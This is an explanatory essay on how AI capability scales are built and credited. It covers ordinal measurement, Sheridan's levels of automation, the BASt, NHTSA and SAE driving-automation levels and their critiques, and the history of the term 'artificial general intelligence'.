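# How scales of AI capability levels are made, and who gets credit when they resemble each other

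## What a scale of AI capability levels is, and what it means to get credit for one

A capability scale sorts AI systems into ranked levels by what they can do. AI companies, public bodies and academic researchers have published several since 2023, often with a chatbot near the bottom and a machine that outperforms every human at the top. Many use artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a reference point, meaning roughly an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. A well-known example is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Position* as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

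Some of these scales are quite similar, and who thought of an idea first depends on which part of a scale is in question.

### The parts of a scale

In an invented example, a translators' association wants to rank programs that translate Spanish news stories into English. It picks fifty stories and pays a hundred people to translate them. The programs translate the same fifty, judges mark every translation without knowing who or what wrote it, and the association gives each program a level.

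| Level | Name | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | outscore at least 10 of the 100 people |
| 2 | Working | outscore at least 50 |
| 3 | Professional | outscore at least 90 |

The *dimension* is quality at translating Spanish news into English, so a program's level doesn't measure its speed or how well it translates poetry. The three *levels* are the ranks. Each *threshold*, the condition a program must meet to get a level, is the number of people it must beat. The hundred people are the *reference class*, the group the association compares programs with. The association is the *rating authority*. It wrote the thresholds, runs the test, and assigns the levels, and it can change any of these later.

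Changing one of these parts can change the verdict even though the software stays the same. If the hundred people are second-year students of Spanish and a program beats 55 of them, it reaches Level 2. If they are certified translators, the same program may beat only four, which earns it no level at all. The phrase "human level" also depends on which humans are meant. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a proposal for judging rival definitions of AGI, points out that the median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and the whole human population set different bars. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose adults who already have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level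 AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that when AI researchers recruit people for comparison, they mostly settle for whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

Thresholds vary widely in precision. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets precise ones. To reach its "Agentic LLM" rank, a system built on a large language model must, among other things, handle at least three tools and succeed at least 60 per cent of the time when conditions shift mildly. The 60 per cent cutoff is still a judgement, and particular fields can tighten the numbers over time, so the same level may be harder to earn in later years. Google DeepMind's scheme uses a vaguer condition for Level 1, "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*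 noted in 2024 that the scheme fixed neither the tasks nor the number of them that would make a system general.

Suppose the biggest member of the association that issues the ratings sells translation software. The ratings might still be correct. Similarly, Aguilera Briones argues that a party's stake in whether a system counts as AGI does not make the party's criterion false, but does weaken it as a public standard. For any definition, Aguilera Briones therefore proposes recording who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, what outside check or appeal exists, and who may revise the rule.

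### Order without distance

The translation scale is an *ordinal* scale, which gives the order of its levels but not the distance between them, so arithmetic on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 is not justified. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), gives the standard account. It sorts scales into four kinds, according to which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, the numbers can be changed in any way that keeps their order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

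The average of several levels depends on the numbers used to label them, even when their order stays the same. Suppose one company has programs at Levels 1 and 3, and a rival has two programs at Level 2. Both companies average 2. If the top level is labeled 10 instead of 3, the first company averages 5.5 and the rival still averages 2. If the levels are labeled 1, 9 and 10, the first company averages 5.5 and the rival averages 9, though the programs haven't changed. Stevens did not want to outlaw such averages, since psychologists often got useful results from them, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

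Stevens's classic example of an ordinal scale was the hardness of minerals. On the Mohs scale, topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but by an absolute measure corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond about four times as hard as corundum. The Mohs numbers don't show these ratios because the scale only ranks minerals by which scratches which. Other tests of hardness, such as the Brinell and Vickers tests, do allow ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

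Percentiles make the mistake easier. The translation thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 are evenly spaced in the number of translators a program outperforms, but not necessarily in skill. If most of the hundred translators are about equally good, a small improvement could move a program past seventy of them, while passing the last ten might take years. So a program's rise of one level last year is no reason to expect another this year. Morris and colleagues warn that systems may not move through their levels at a steady rate.

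Romero and colleagues try to build an AI scale on which the distance between levels has a fixed meaning. They place a question at level $L=-\log_B p$, where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and $B$ is a base that they estimate for each capability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer sits at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3, so each step up means that ten times fewer people succeed. A weakness is that nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers take results from school assessments and cognitive tests and have a language model estimate how everyone else would have done. The scale also measures difficulty by how few people can answer a question, and I see no guarantee that questions equally hard for people are equally hard for a machine.

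### Two dimensions, and systems with no order between them

Suppose the association adds a second dimension, the number of language pairs a program can handle. Program A translates only Spanish into English, at Level 3. Program B handles sixty language pairs, all at Level 1. Which program is better?

Under the cautious rule, one program ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both dimensions and better on at least one. A is better than B on quality but worse on range, so neither ranks above the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a partial order. One can still force such programs into a list, but a higher place may not mean a better program. Under the definition in *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data* (2024), an item may be placed above another either because it is better or because the two are incomparable.

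Google DeepMind's scheme has the same structure, with separate measures for performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it does that well). Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 among narrow systems, and the ChatGPT of 2023 at Level 1 among general ones. AlphaFold's higher level does not necessarily mean it was the more advanced AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

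The usual way around this is to reduce everything to one number, but then the ranking depends on how each part is weighted. If range counts heavily, Program B comes out on top. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, criticises single-number indices in general for this. It cites a warning from the research group Epoch AI that specialised models can score low on Epoch's own index while being very capable in their field.

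### What people use the scales for

How much these defects matter depends on what the scale is used for. A scale used only as *common vocabulary* can be quite loose. Translators could usefully talk about "draft-quality software" without anyone running the test, provided they mean roughly the same thing by it. Aguilera Briones accepts that people who only want to coordinate can tolerate vagueness that would be unacceptable in a formal ruling.

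*Comparing models* also requires both systems to face the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same reference class. The levels only need to be in order, since the question is which system is better, but broad levels will hide differences. For example, a program that beats 51 people and one that beats 89 are both at Level 2.

For *tracking progress*, the thresholds also have to stay fixed so that Level 2 means the same thing from year to year. Forecasting the date of Level 3 requires some idea of how far apart the levels are, which an ordinal scale cannot provide.

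A scale can also *trigger safeguards*, obliging a developer to take precautions when it reaches a level. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed something along these lines for superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they want AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. A false alarm wastes effort but a missed alarm may do serious harm, so it makes sense to set the threshold early and accept some false positives. Calculating the risk is more demanding. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the mathematical tools of reliability engineering and risk analysis require variables of a known scale type, and a bare level number will often be the wrong type.

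*Settling contracts* is harder still, because the parties have a financial interest in opposite answers. For years Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Willison (2026) remarked in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs something more concrete. According to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies had added a condition that the systems must be able to earn early investors around $100 billion. This gives a specific amount, but the parties could still disagree about whether a system is "able to earn" it.

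In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their deal so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Six months later they amended the deal again, and Microsoft (2026) described OpenAI's remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. Microsoft gave simplicity and predictability as its reasons, which is consistent with the threshold having been more trouble than it was worth.

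Public claims of AGI need to be as precise as contracts, but they are usually less so. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Naming a test would not have been enough, because a model's score can depend on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, Astra would fail with the standard software and pass with the other.

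### What there is to take credit for

In 1812, Friedrich Mohs published the mineral hardness scale that carries his name. But in about 300 BC, Theophrastus had already mentioned comparing stones by scratching them. Mohs deserves credit for the ten steps from talc to diamond, but not for the idea of ordering minerals by scratching them.

An AI scale has four elements to distinguish. The *name* is what people call the scale or the thing it measures. The *idea of ranking* is that these systems can be sorted into levels at all. The *particular levels* are defined by their number, order and thresholds. The *wording* is the text of the labels and descriptions. A rival association could take the idea of ranking translation software but set entirely different thresholds. It could also keep the thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 but rewrite every sentence. Plagiarism rules and copyright law treat these cases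 differently.

A single paper can credit several sources. Morris and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud and liken their levels to the existing levels for self-driving cars. They later renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional" without changing its place on the scale.

Three more terms apply when two people have the same idea. *Priority* means being the first to make an idea public, and is mostly a matter of dates. *Independent invention* means that two parties reached the same idea without knowledge of each other. Mohs, for example, worked out a classification of crystals independently of Christian Samuel Weiss. *Attribution* is the public statement, by citation or acknowledgement, of whose work an idea draws on. Stevens touched on all three in his four-page 1946 article. In a footnote, he claims priority by dating an essentially equivalent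 classification to a 1941 congress talk, and gives attribution by thanking the mathematician G. D. Birkhoff for a discussion that led to the finished table. He also mentions independent invention, writing that work on judging ratios of sensation had "started independently in several laboratories".

Publishing a scale first is different from influencing a later one. If one association publishes its translation scale in March and another publishes a nearly identical one in May, the March group has priority. Whether the May group owes it credit depends on whether they had seen the March scale. They might have copied it or had the same idea independently, or both groups might have borrowed from an older scale for human translators. The similarity between the two scales isn't enough to show which happened. Finding out requires drafts, correspondence, citations or someone's account of what they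 had read.

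## The levels of driving automation and the scales before them

The levels for self-driving cars, which AI laboratories have used as an analogy for their own levels, come from SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE took most of them from a German research institute. The idea of a numbered list of ways to split a job between a person and a machine is older than both organisations' levels. It goes back at least to 1978, in work on undersea robots.

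### Ten ways to share a job with a computer

In the 1970s, deep-water work was taking divers to the limits of safety, and nobody could build a robot that would do the work alone. Engineers could build a remote-controlled vehicle with cameras, mechanical arms and a small computer to help the operator. At MIT, for example, T. L. Brooks was developing a system in which the operator showed an arm how to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, saved the steps, and could then start the whole sequence with one button. The operator could take back the controls at any moment, so the arm was neither manual nor fully automatic.

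*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review from the same laboratory, distinguished ten levels of automation. The levels rank ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer, based on who works out the options, who picks one, who carries it out, and what the person is told about it. At Level 1 the person makes all the decisions and the computer only implements them. At Level 2 the computer helps by working out the options. At Level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At Level 7 it does the whole job and always reports what it did, at Level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at Level 9 only if it decides that the person should know. At Level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

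The scale does not measure skill. A computer that acted without asking and never reported back would be at Level 10 even if it chose badly every time. The levels also mix two dimensions, the work left to the computer and what the person learns afterwards. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in the second.

Later versions kept the numbers but changed what some of them meant. At Level 1 of the 1978 list, the computer implements the person's decision. In Sheridan's 1980 version, which Functionize's *Levels of Automation in Testing* reproduces for software testers, the person both makes the decision and implements it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, define Level 1 as no computer assistance. An arm that only carries out orders therefore fits Level 1 of the first list but not of the other two. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia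 for petroleum engineers, prints a "revised" list in which the machine again has a role at Level 1. All of these lists carry Sheridan's name, so a reference to "Sheridan's levels" is incomplete without a date.

The 2000 paper also made a bigger change by dividing a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and giving each its own level. A system for air traffic controllers might gather and analyse radar data with almost no help, yet leave every decision to the controller. Four numbers describe this better than one, but one system can be ahead on analysis and another on action, so that neither ranks above the other, as with the translation programs in the previous section.

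Many other scales followed. Endsley and Kaber developed a ten-level model in the late 1990s for factories, remote operation, air traffic control and piloting, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020). They wanted to help designers divide tasks sensibly between people and machines, not to encourage as much automation as possible. Railways have their own scale, with four Grades of Automation.

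### Three scales for cars

By the early 2010s, prototypes could drive themselves on some roads, and lawyers had to work out who counted as the driver. An expert group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) classified the possible kinds of automation for a study of the legal consequences, published in German in 2012 and in English in July 2013. In between, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defined its own levels in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. The statement, released at the end of May 2013, also gave states recommendations on testing self-driving vehicles, as Roads & Bridges' *NHTSA unveils new policy, recommendations on self-driving vehicles* (2013) reported. Nevada, California and Florida had already passed laws on the subject, according to *NHTSA Maps Strategies for Driverless Car Safety* (2013).

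SAE published its version in January 2014 as J3016. Smith's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* describes it as a 12-page report by a committee of industry and government experts, on which Smith also served.

| What the car does | BASt | NHTSA (2013) | SAE (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on a sustained basis | Driver only | 0 No automation | 0 No automation |
| Steers or controls speed | Assisted | 1 Function-specific automation | 1 Driver assistance |
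| Does both, while the driver watches the road | Partially automated | 2 Combined function automation | 2 Partial automation |
| Does all the driving, but a person must take over on request | Highly automated | 3 Limited self-driving automation | 3 Conditional automation |
| Does all the driving in some conditions and needs nobody to take over | Fully automated | 3 or 4 | 4 High automation |
| Drives wherever a person could | (none) | 4 Full self-driving automation | 5 Full automation |

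The rows match only roughly. NHTSA gave electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels in a skid, as an example of Level 1. SAE leaves it out because the system acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. NHTSA also required a Level 4 vehicle to do the driving for an entire trip. A feature that needs no help on the motorway but can't go beyond the exit would therefore be Level 4 on SAE's scale but not on NHTSA's.

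The names of the levels are easier to confuse than the numbers. In BASt, the German scheme, "highly automated" describes a car whose driver must be ready to take over. SAE calls this "conditional" and uses "high automation" for the next level up, which BASt had called "fully automated". SAE's "full automation" means a car that can drive anywhere a person can, a category BASt didn't have, so two engineers discussing full automation in 2014 could have meant different machines.

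SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the latest edition of J3016, acknowledges that SAE "largely adopted the BASt levels" after reviewing the German report and holding discussions with BASt. One of the committee's principles was to "start with what has already been done and change only what is necessary". The document also lists what SAE changed. SAE added a sixth level, renamed the others to fit, defined supporting terms, spelled out what distinguishes each level from the next, and wrote explanations and examples. The international association of carmakers, OICA, later adopted the BASt levels too, aligned their English names with SAE's and added a sixth level for full automation.

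SAE credits BASt with the particular levels and claims the top level and much of the wording for itself, but it does not say where the idea of ranking came from. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), a critique of the driving levels, traces the idea of levels of automation to Sheridan's work in 1978. The reference list of SAE's 2021 edition includes neither Sheridan and Verplank nor NHTSA's 2013 statement. This doesn't prove that SAE's committee used Sheridan's work without credit. By 2014, engineers had been ranking automation from all-human to all-machine for decades, and the committee could have met the idea in many places, including the BASt report.

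The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers, compared all three scales while developing its advice on automation levels. Its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* found that SAE's scale best fitted the project's five criteria. The project then elaborated on the SAE levels, and SAE acknowledges in J3016 that it drew lessons from the project.

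### How a feature gets its level

SAE defines its levels in terms of the *dynamic driving task*. This task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events, and making decisions such as when to overtake, but not choosing a destination or departure time. A feature's level depends on whether the driver or the system does each part of the task, which of them takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the feature works only under certain conditions.

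| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

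The conditions under which a feature can work are its *operational design domain*. They may include types of road, speeds, weather, times of day or a particular district of a city. At Level 5 the domain is called "unlimited", but there are exceptions. A Level 5 car may wait out a flood or a white-out snowstorm that a human couldn't drive through either, and it may be limited to the United States for legal or commercial reasons. John Krafcik, then chief executive of the self-driving company Waymo, doubted in 2018 that the industry would ever reach Level 5, because there would always be some constraint.

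Suppose a carmaker sells an invented feature called Jam Pilot, which drives the car in slow, dense motorway traffic. Its level follows from a series of questions:

1. Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis? Yes. Automatic emergency braking would stop here, at Level 0, because it intervenes only for a moment.
2. Does it do both at the same time? Yes, so it is at least Level 2. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, but leaves the steering to the driver, would be Level 1.
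3. Does it also watch the road and react to everything that the driving requires? Yes. The carmaker designed it to cope with cars that cut in, and the driver may read a book. That makes it at least Level 3. If its design relied on the driver to keep watching, it would be Level 2.
4. Does it cope by itself when a part fails or the jam clears? No. It asks the driver to take over, so it is Level 3.

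The fifth question, about limits on conditions, separates Level 4 from Level 5 and would matter only if the answer to the fourth had been yes.

The fourth answer holds even if the jam clears, the driver ignores the request, and Jam Pilot stops the car in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE treats such a stop as a last resort outside the scale, so it does not count as the system taking over. A Level 4 feature must be able to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition whenever it needs to, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and calling for roadside assistance. If Jam Pilot could do this in most cases but not all, it would still be Level 3, and SAE forbids calling it "partial Level 4" or giving it a fraction such as 3.5.

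Many cars have several driving automation features. One car could have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, Jam Pilot at Level 3 and a Level 4 system that parks the empty car. SAE therefore assigns levels to features, not vehicles, and the level at any moment depends on which feature the driver has switched on.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to how it designed the feature to work. SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. Jam Pilot remains Level 3 even if the driver falls asleep while it is on, and the driver still officially counts as the person who is ready to drive. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't drop to Level 4 because it meets one road that it can't handle. Likewise, a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even if an employee sits at the wheel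 and intervenes to prevent crashes.

This makes sense because drivers need to know their role before they set off, and a feature's level would be of little use to them if it changed with every mistake the feature made. But a level therefore describes only the role the manufacturer intended for the driver, and is very weak evidence of how well the car drives.

### Revisions and regulators

SAE International has revised J3016 three times without changing the number or order of the levels. In the first edition, SAE described a feature's limits in terms of "driving modes", such as high-speed cruising. In 2016, it replaced these with a broader concept, the operational design domain. In 2018, it added terms, corrected errors and tried to clear up misunderstandings.

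SAE wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The edition added definitions for remote driving and remote assistance and adopted the name "driver support" for Levels 1 and 2, as Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reported. It also revised the explanation of the difference between Levels 3 and 4. In July 2026, the web store of the American National Standards Institute still listed the 2021 edition as the most recent.

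*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) is a history that SAE published for the scale's tenth anniversary. It presents this growth as a record of what engineers learned. The early text dealt mainly with technology. Later editions covered people's roles more fully, and then whole fleets and the remote centres that assist them. A less kind reading is that the six levels were hard to define, since explaining them came to take more than three times the original 12 pages.

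Early in 2016, NHTSA's *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* still defined fully autonomous vehicles by Level 4 of the agency's own scale. On 20 September that year, the US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's levels in its federal policy. Under that policy, as Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported, manufacturers determine the level of their own systems. NHTSA reviews the designation and tells the manufacturer if it disagrees. SAE made J3016 free so that legislatures could use it easily, according to Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*.

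Adoption by governments gave regulatory consequences to a scale that SAE describes as "technical rather than legal" and as imposing no requirements. By 2020, according to Canellas and Haga, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. Where such a limit applies, a manufacturer has a reason to design its feature around a supervising driver and call it Level 2, even if the feature could drive without supervision most of the time. Because the manufacturer also assigns the level, it has a stake in its own rating. NHTSA's review provides some protection, but the agency has to judge what the manufacturer intended the feature to do, which no test can settle.

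### Whether the levels mislead people

SAE hoped its levels would be useful to journalists, lawyers and the public as well as engineers. How well do ordinary drivers understand them?

The MIT AgeLab, which studies technology and ageing, tested this with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports in July 2018. They recruited 292 licensed vehicle owners with at least five years' driving experience through notices online and on MIT websites. Of these, 111 saw SAE's names and definitions, and 181 saw one of three simpler versions written by the researchers. For each of six types of automation, participants read a definition and reported which tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these.

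In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues report an average score of 2.77 out of 4, which they call a low to moderate understanding. Their longer account of the same survey, *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (2018), gives the same average but a maximum of 5. The result is poor either way, since answering by coin toss would average 2 out of 4, or 2.5 out of 5.

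Participants did best at the two ends of the scale, where either the person or the car does nearly everything, and found the middle confusing. The researchers' simpler wording did not help much. For each type, they compared SAE's wording with the best-scoring of their own three versions, which gave them an advantage. Their wording did significantly better on two types, SAE's did significantly better on two others, and the remaining two showed no significant difference. The survey is evidence that people find six categories hard to tell apart, but not that SAE's wording is especially bad.

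The sample also calls for caution, because the average participant was over 60 and people who answer notices on MIT websites aren't a cross-section of drivers. The question about the researchers' equivalent of Level 4, a car that does all the driving in limited conditions such as on highways, may also have been unfair. The best version of this car scored only 1.62. The right answer was that the person has nothing to do, but a participant who thought about the roads before and after the highway could reasonably have ticked every box.

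Seppelt and colleagues concluded that two categories, "driving" and "riding", might serve the public better. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers a similar rule, under which anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. This rule puts the line between Levels 2 and 3, though Level 3 fits awkwardly because the rider may have to take over the driving at short notice.

Streetsblog's opinion piece *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) criticized a later survey by J.D. Power, an MIT consortium and an education group. It objected that the survey's questions didn't follow SAE's definitions, and that drivers probably wouldn't have understood questions that did. It added that SAE's official chart, which the survey used as a source, oversimplifies Level 3. The piece may have been referring to the chart's statement that people must drive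 when the feature asks them to. The full standard also expects them to notice an obvious fault, such as broken suspension, even when the feature hasn't asked them to drive. If SAE's own chart doesn't describe Level 3 correctly, it is unreasonable to expect drivers to understand it correctly.

A more serious accusation is that the levels encourage dangerous designs. Canellas and Haga, who had worked on automation in aviation and military operations, begin with Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla crashed into a highway barrier. Tesla blamed inattention. Canellas and Haga reply that Level 2 gives the driver a job that people are bad at. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch it for long periods and take over immediately in an emergency. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up this kind of monitoring for long. They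 compare the driver's job to joining a two-person team in which only your teammate gets the instructions, but you may have to finish the assignment without warning and are at fault if the team fails.

Canellas and Haga blame the levels because a list of who does what treats driving as separate jobs. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver, whether or not it makes sense as a job for a person. In support, they cite Sheridan, who wrote in 2018 that levels of automation were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" and that NHTSA's driving categories were an example of levels that didn't suit their context. But Sheridan's 2000 paper with Parasuraman and Wickens had offered its model as an "objective basis" for choosing what to automate and how far. That isn't quite a prescription, but designers could reasonably have taken it as advice. According to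 EE World's report on a journal issue on the subject, by 2018 Sheridan expected the design of large systems to remain a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

The evidence that people are poor monitors is strong and counts against many Level 2 features, but it doesn't show that the levels caused those features to exist. Carmakers could sell cruise control and automatic steering together before the combination had a number, and SAE's definition clearly requires the driver to supervise. SAE also states that a level implies no judgement about performance, so "Level 2" doesn't mean that a feature is safe. The case against the levels is more convincing for regulation. A state that exempts Level 2 from its rules treats it as the safe end of the scale, although the crashes suggest that it isn't.

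The last complaint is that numbered levels make more automation look like progress. In 2012, before J3016 existed, the US Defense Science Board warned in a report that people often misread levels of autonomy as steps of increasing difficulty. SAE answers that its levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that Level 4 isn't better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or bound to come later. It cites driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on enclosed tracks and count as Level 4, but are much easier to build than a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads.

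SAE's levels are ordinal, so "nominal" is the wrong word for them, at least in Stevens's sense, in which the numbers are mere labels. From Level 0 to Level 4 the system takes over more and more of the driving, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it can do so. *Automated Driving* (2014), SAE International's summary of the first edition, advertised "a step-wise progression through the levels". The levels rank systems by how much of the driving the manufacturer has designed them to take on, not by how well they drive.

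## Who first used the term "artificial general intelligence"

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and war. The people who made the term common seem to have got it from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg suggested it as a book title in 2001 or early 2002, apparently without having heard of Gubrud.

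### A paper about nanotechnology and war

Gubrud (1997) wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, dates to November 1997. Gubrud worried about "assemblers", tiny machines that could manufacture weapons and copy themselves. A country that had them might multiply its arsenal in days, so its rivals would be tempted to strike first. Gubrud saw AI as a second route to the same danger. If computers could replace the people who design, build and operate weapons, a war machine could run itself.

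The term appears in the abstract, and Gubrud defined it later in the paper. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They also had to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems didn't have to be conscious or work like a brain.

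Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who later spread the term, told an interviewer that Gubrud had used it "in passing". This is a little ungenerous, since Gubrud defined the term and presented the technology as one of two that Pentagon planners had overlooked. But Gubrud wasn't trying to name a field of research. He also used "advanced artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI" to mean much the same thing, and nothing in the paper suggests that he wanted others to adopt "artificial general intelligence".

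### A title for a book

A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines, at a time when most AI research dealt with specific tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. The book's working title was "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the AI safety institute MIRI, Goertzel recalled thinking that this was too edgy, because specialised AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked "pizazz" but liked the alternatives less.

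He had already told much the same story in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, where he also explained why he objected to "strong AI", the phrase the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. It implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair to a chess champion like Deep Blue. In philosophy, John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines can have minds. "General intelligence", by contrast, was a familiar term in psychology for the common factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

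Goertzel's post dates Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so", while a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote gives 2001. Legg's reply to Goertzel's email would settle the date, but neither of them seems to have published it. Other documents from the time narrow the range.

*Webmind*, an April 2001 article by Goertzel (2001) about his company's software, still used "Real AI" for programs with general intelligence. The new term was in public use by 21 April 2002, when an email from Yudkowsky (2002), *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, announced a draft chapter for a forthcoming book called "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". The initials soon followed in Goertzel's *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*, a list of questions for designers of such systems, which has "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" in its first sentence. Goertzel dated the list 20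 May 2002, and it survives in a copy posted two years later.

The suggestion therefore came no later than 21 April 2002. The earliest possible date is less certain. Wang (2007), one of the book's contributors, writes in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* that work on the collection began in 2001. Goertzel may already have heard the new term when he used "Real AI" in April 2002, since "Real AI" was still the book's main title a year later. The suggestion could date from either 2001 or the first months of 2002.

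The emails and drafts also show a step missing from Goertzel's story. Before the term replaced "Real AI", it was part of the subtitle, and it was still there in August 2002, when the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss published a draft of his own chapter. This fits Goertzel's memory of being unenthusiastic at first.

The hardback of *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) came out on 30 November 2006, but its copyright page gives 2007, which is why Wang dates the book to 2006 and most citations date it to 2007. Goertzel gives 2005 in his post. He may have been thinking of when he and Pennachin finished editing. They wrote in the preface that the book had been three years in the making, so if they started in 2001 or 2002, the preface dates from about 2004 or 2005.

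Goertzel's post has another wrong date. He wrote there that he met Gubrud at the second AGI conference, in 2010, but in the MIRI interview he said they met at AGI-09. The conferences began in 2008, so the second was almost certainly the one in 2009. Because two of the post's dates are wrong, its "2002 or so" is weak evidence against 2001.

The book's date hardly affects who gets credit for using the term first, because Gubrud used it at least four years before the email of April 2002. Dating the term's second appearance to 2007 is off by about five years.

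### Voss's part

Voss gives a different account. According to *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a blog post that summarises an article he wrote in 2017, Voss, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. In a 2024 Intel podcast, Voss recalled that they tried out different ideas for the title before they "decided on artificial general intelligence". He made a stronger claim to Earley Information Science, saying that he "coined that together with two other people".

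These accounts mostly fit together. One person may have proposed the name before all three agreed on it, and Goertzel did say that he had asked a group of friends. The disagreement is about the word "coined". Goertzel and the Google DeepMind paper both credit Legg alone with the phrase. Voss describes a joint decision but doesn't say in any of these accounts who used the phrase first. If coining means thinking of the phrase, the evidence favours Legg. However, all three men were recalling the episode years later, and each has some interest in how people remember it.

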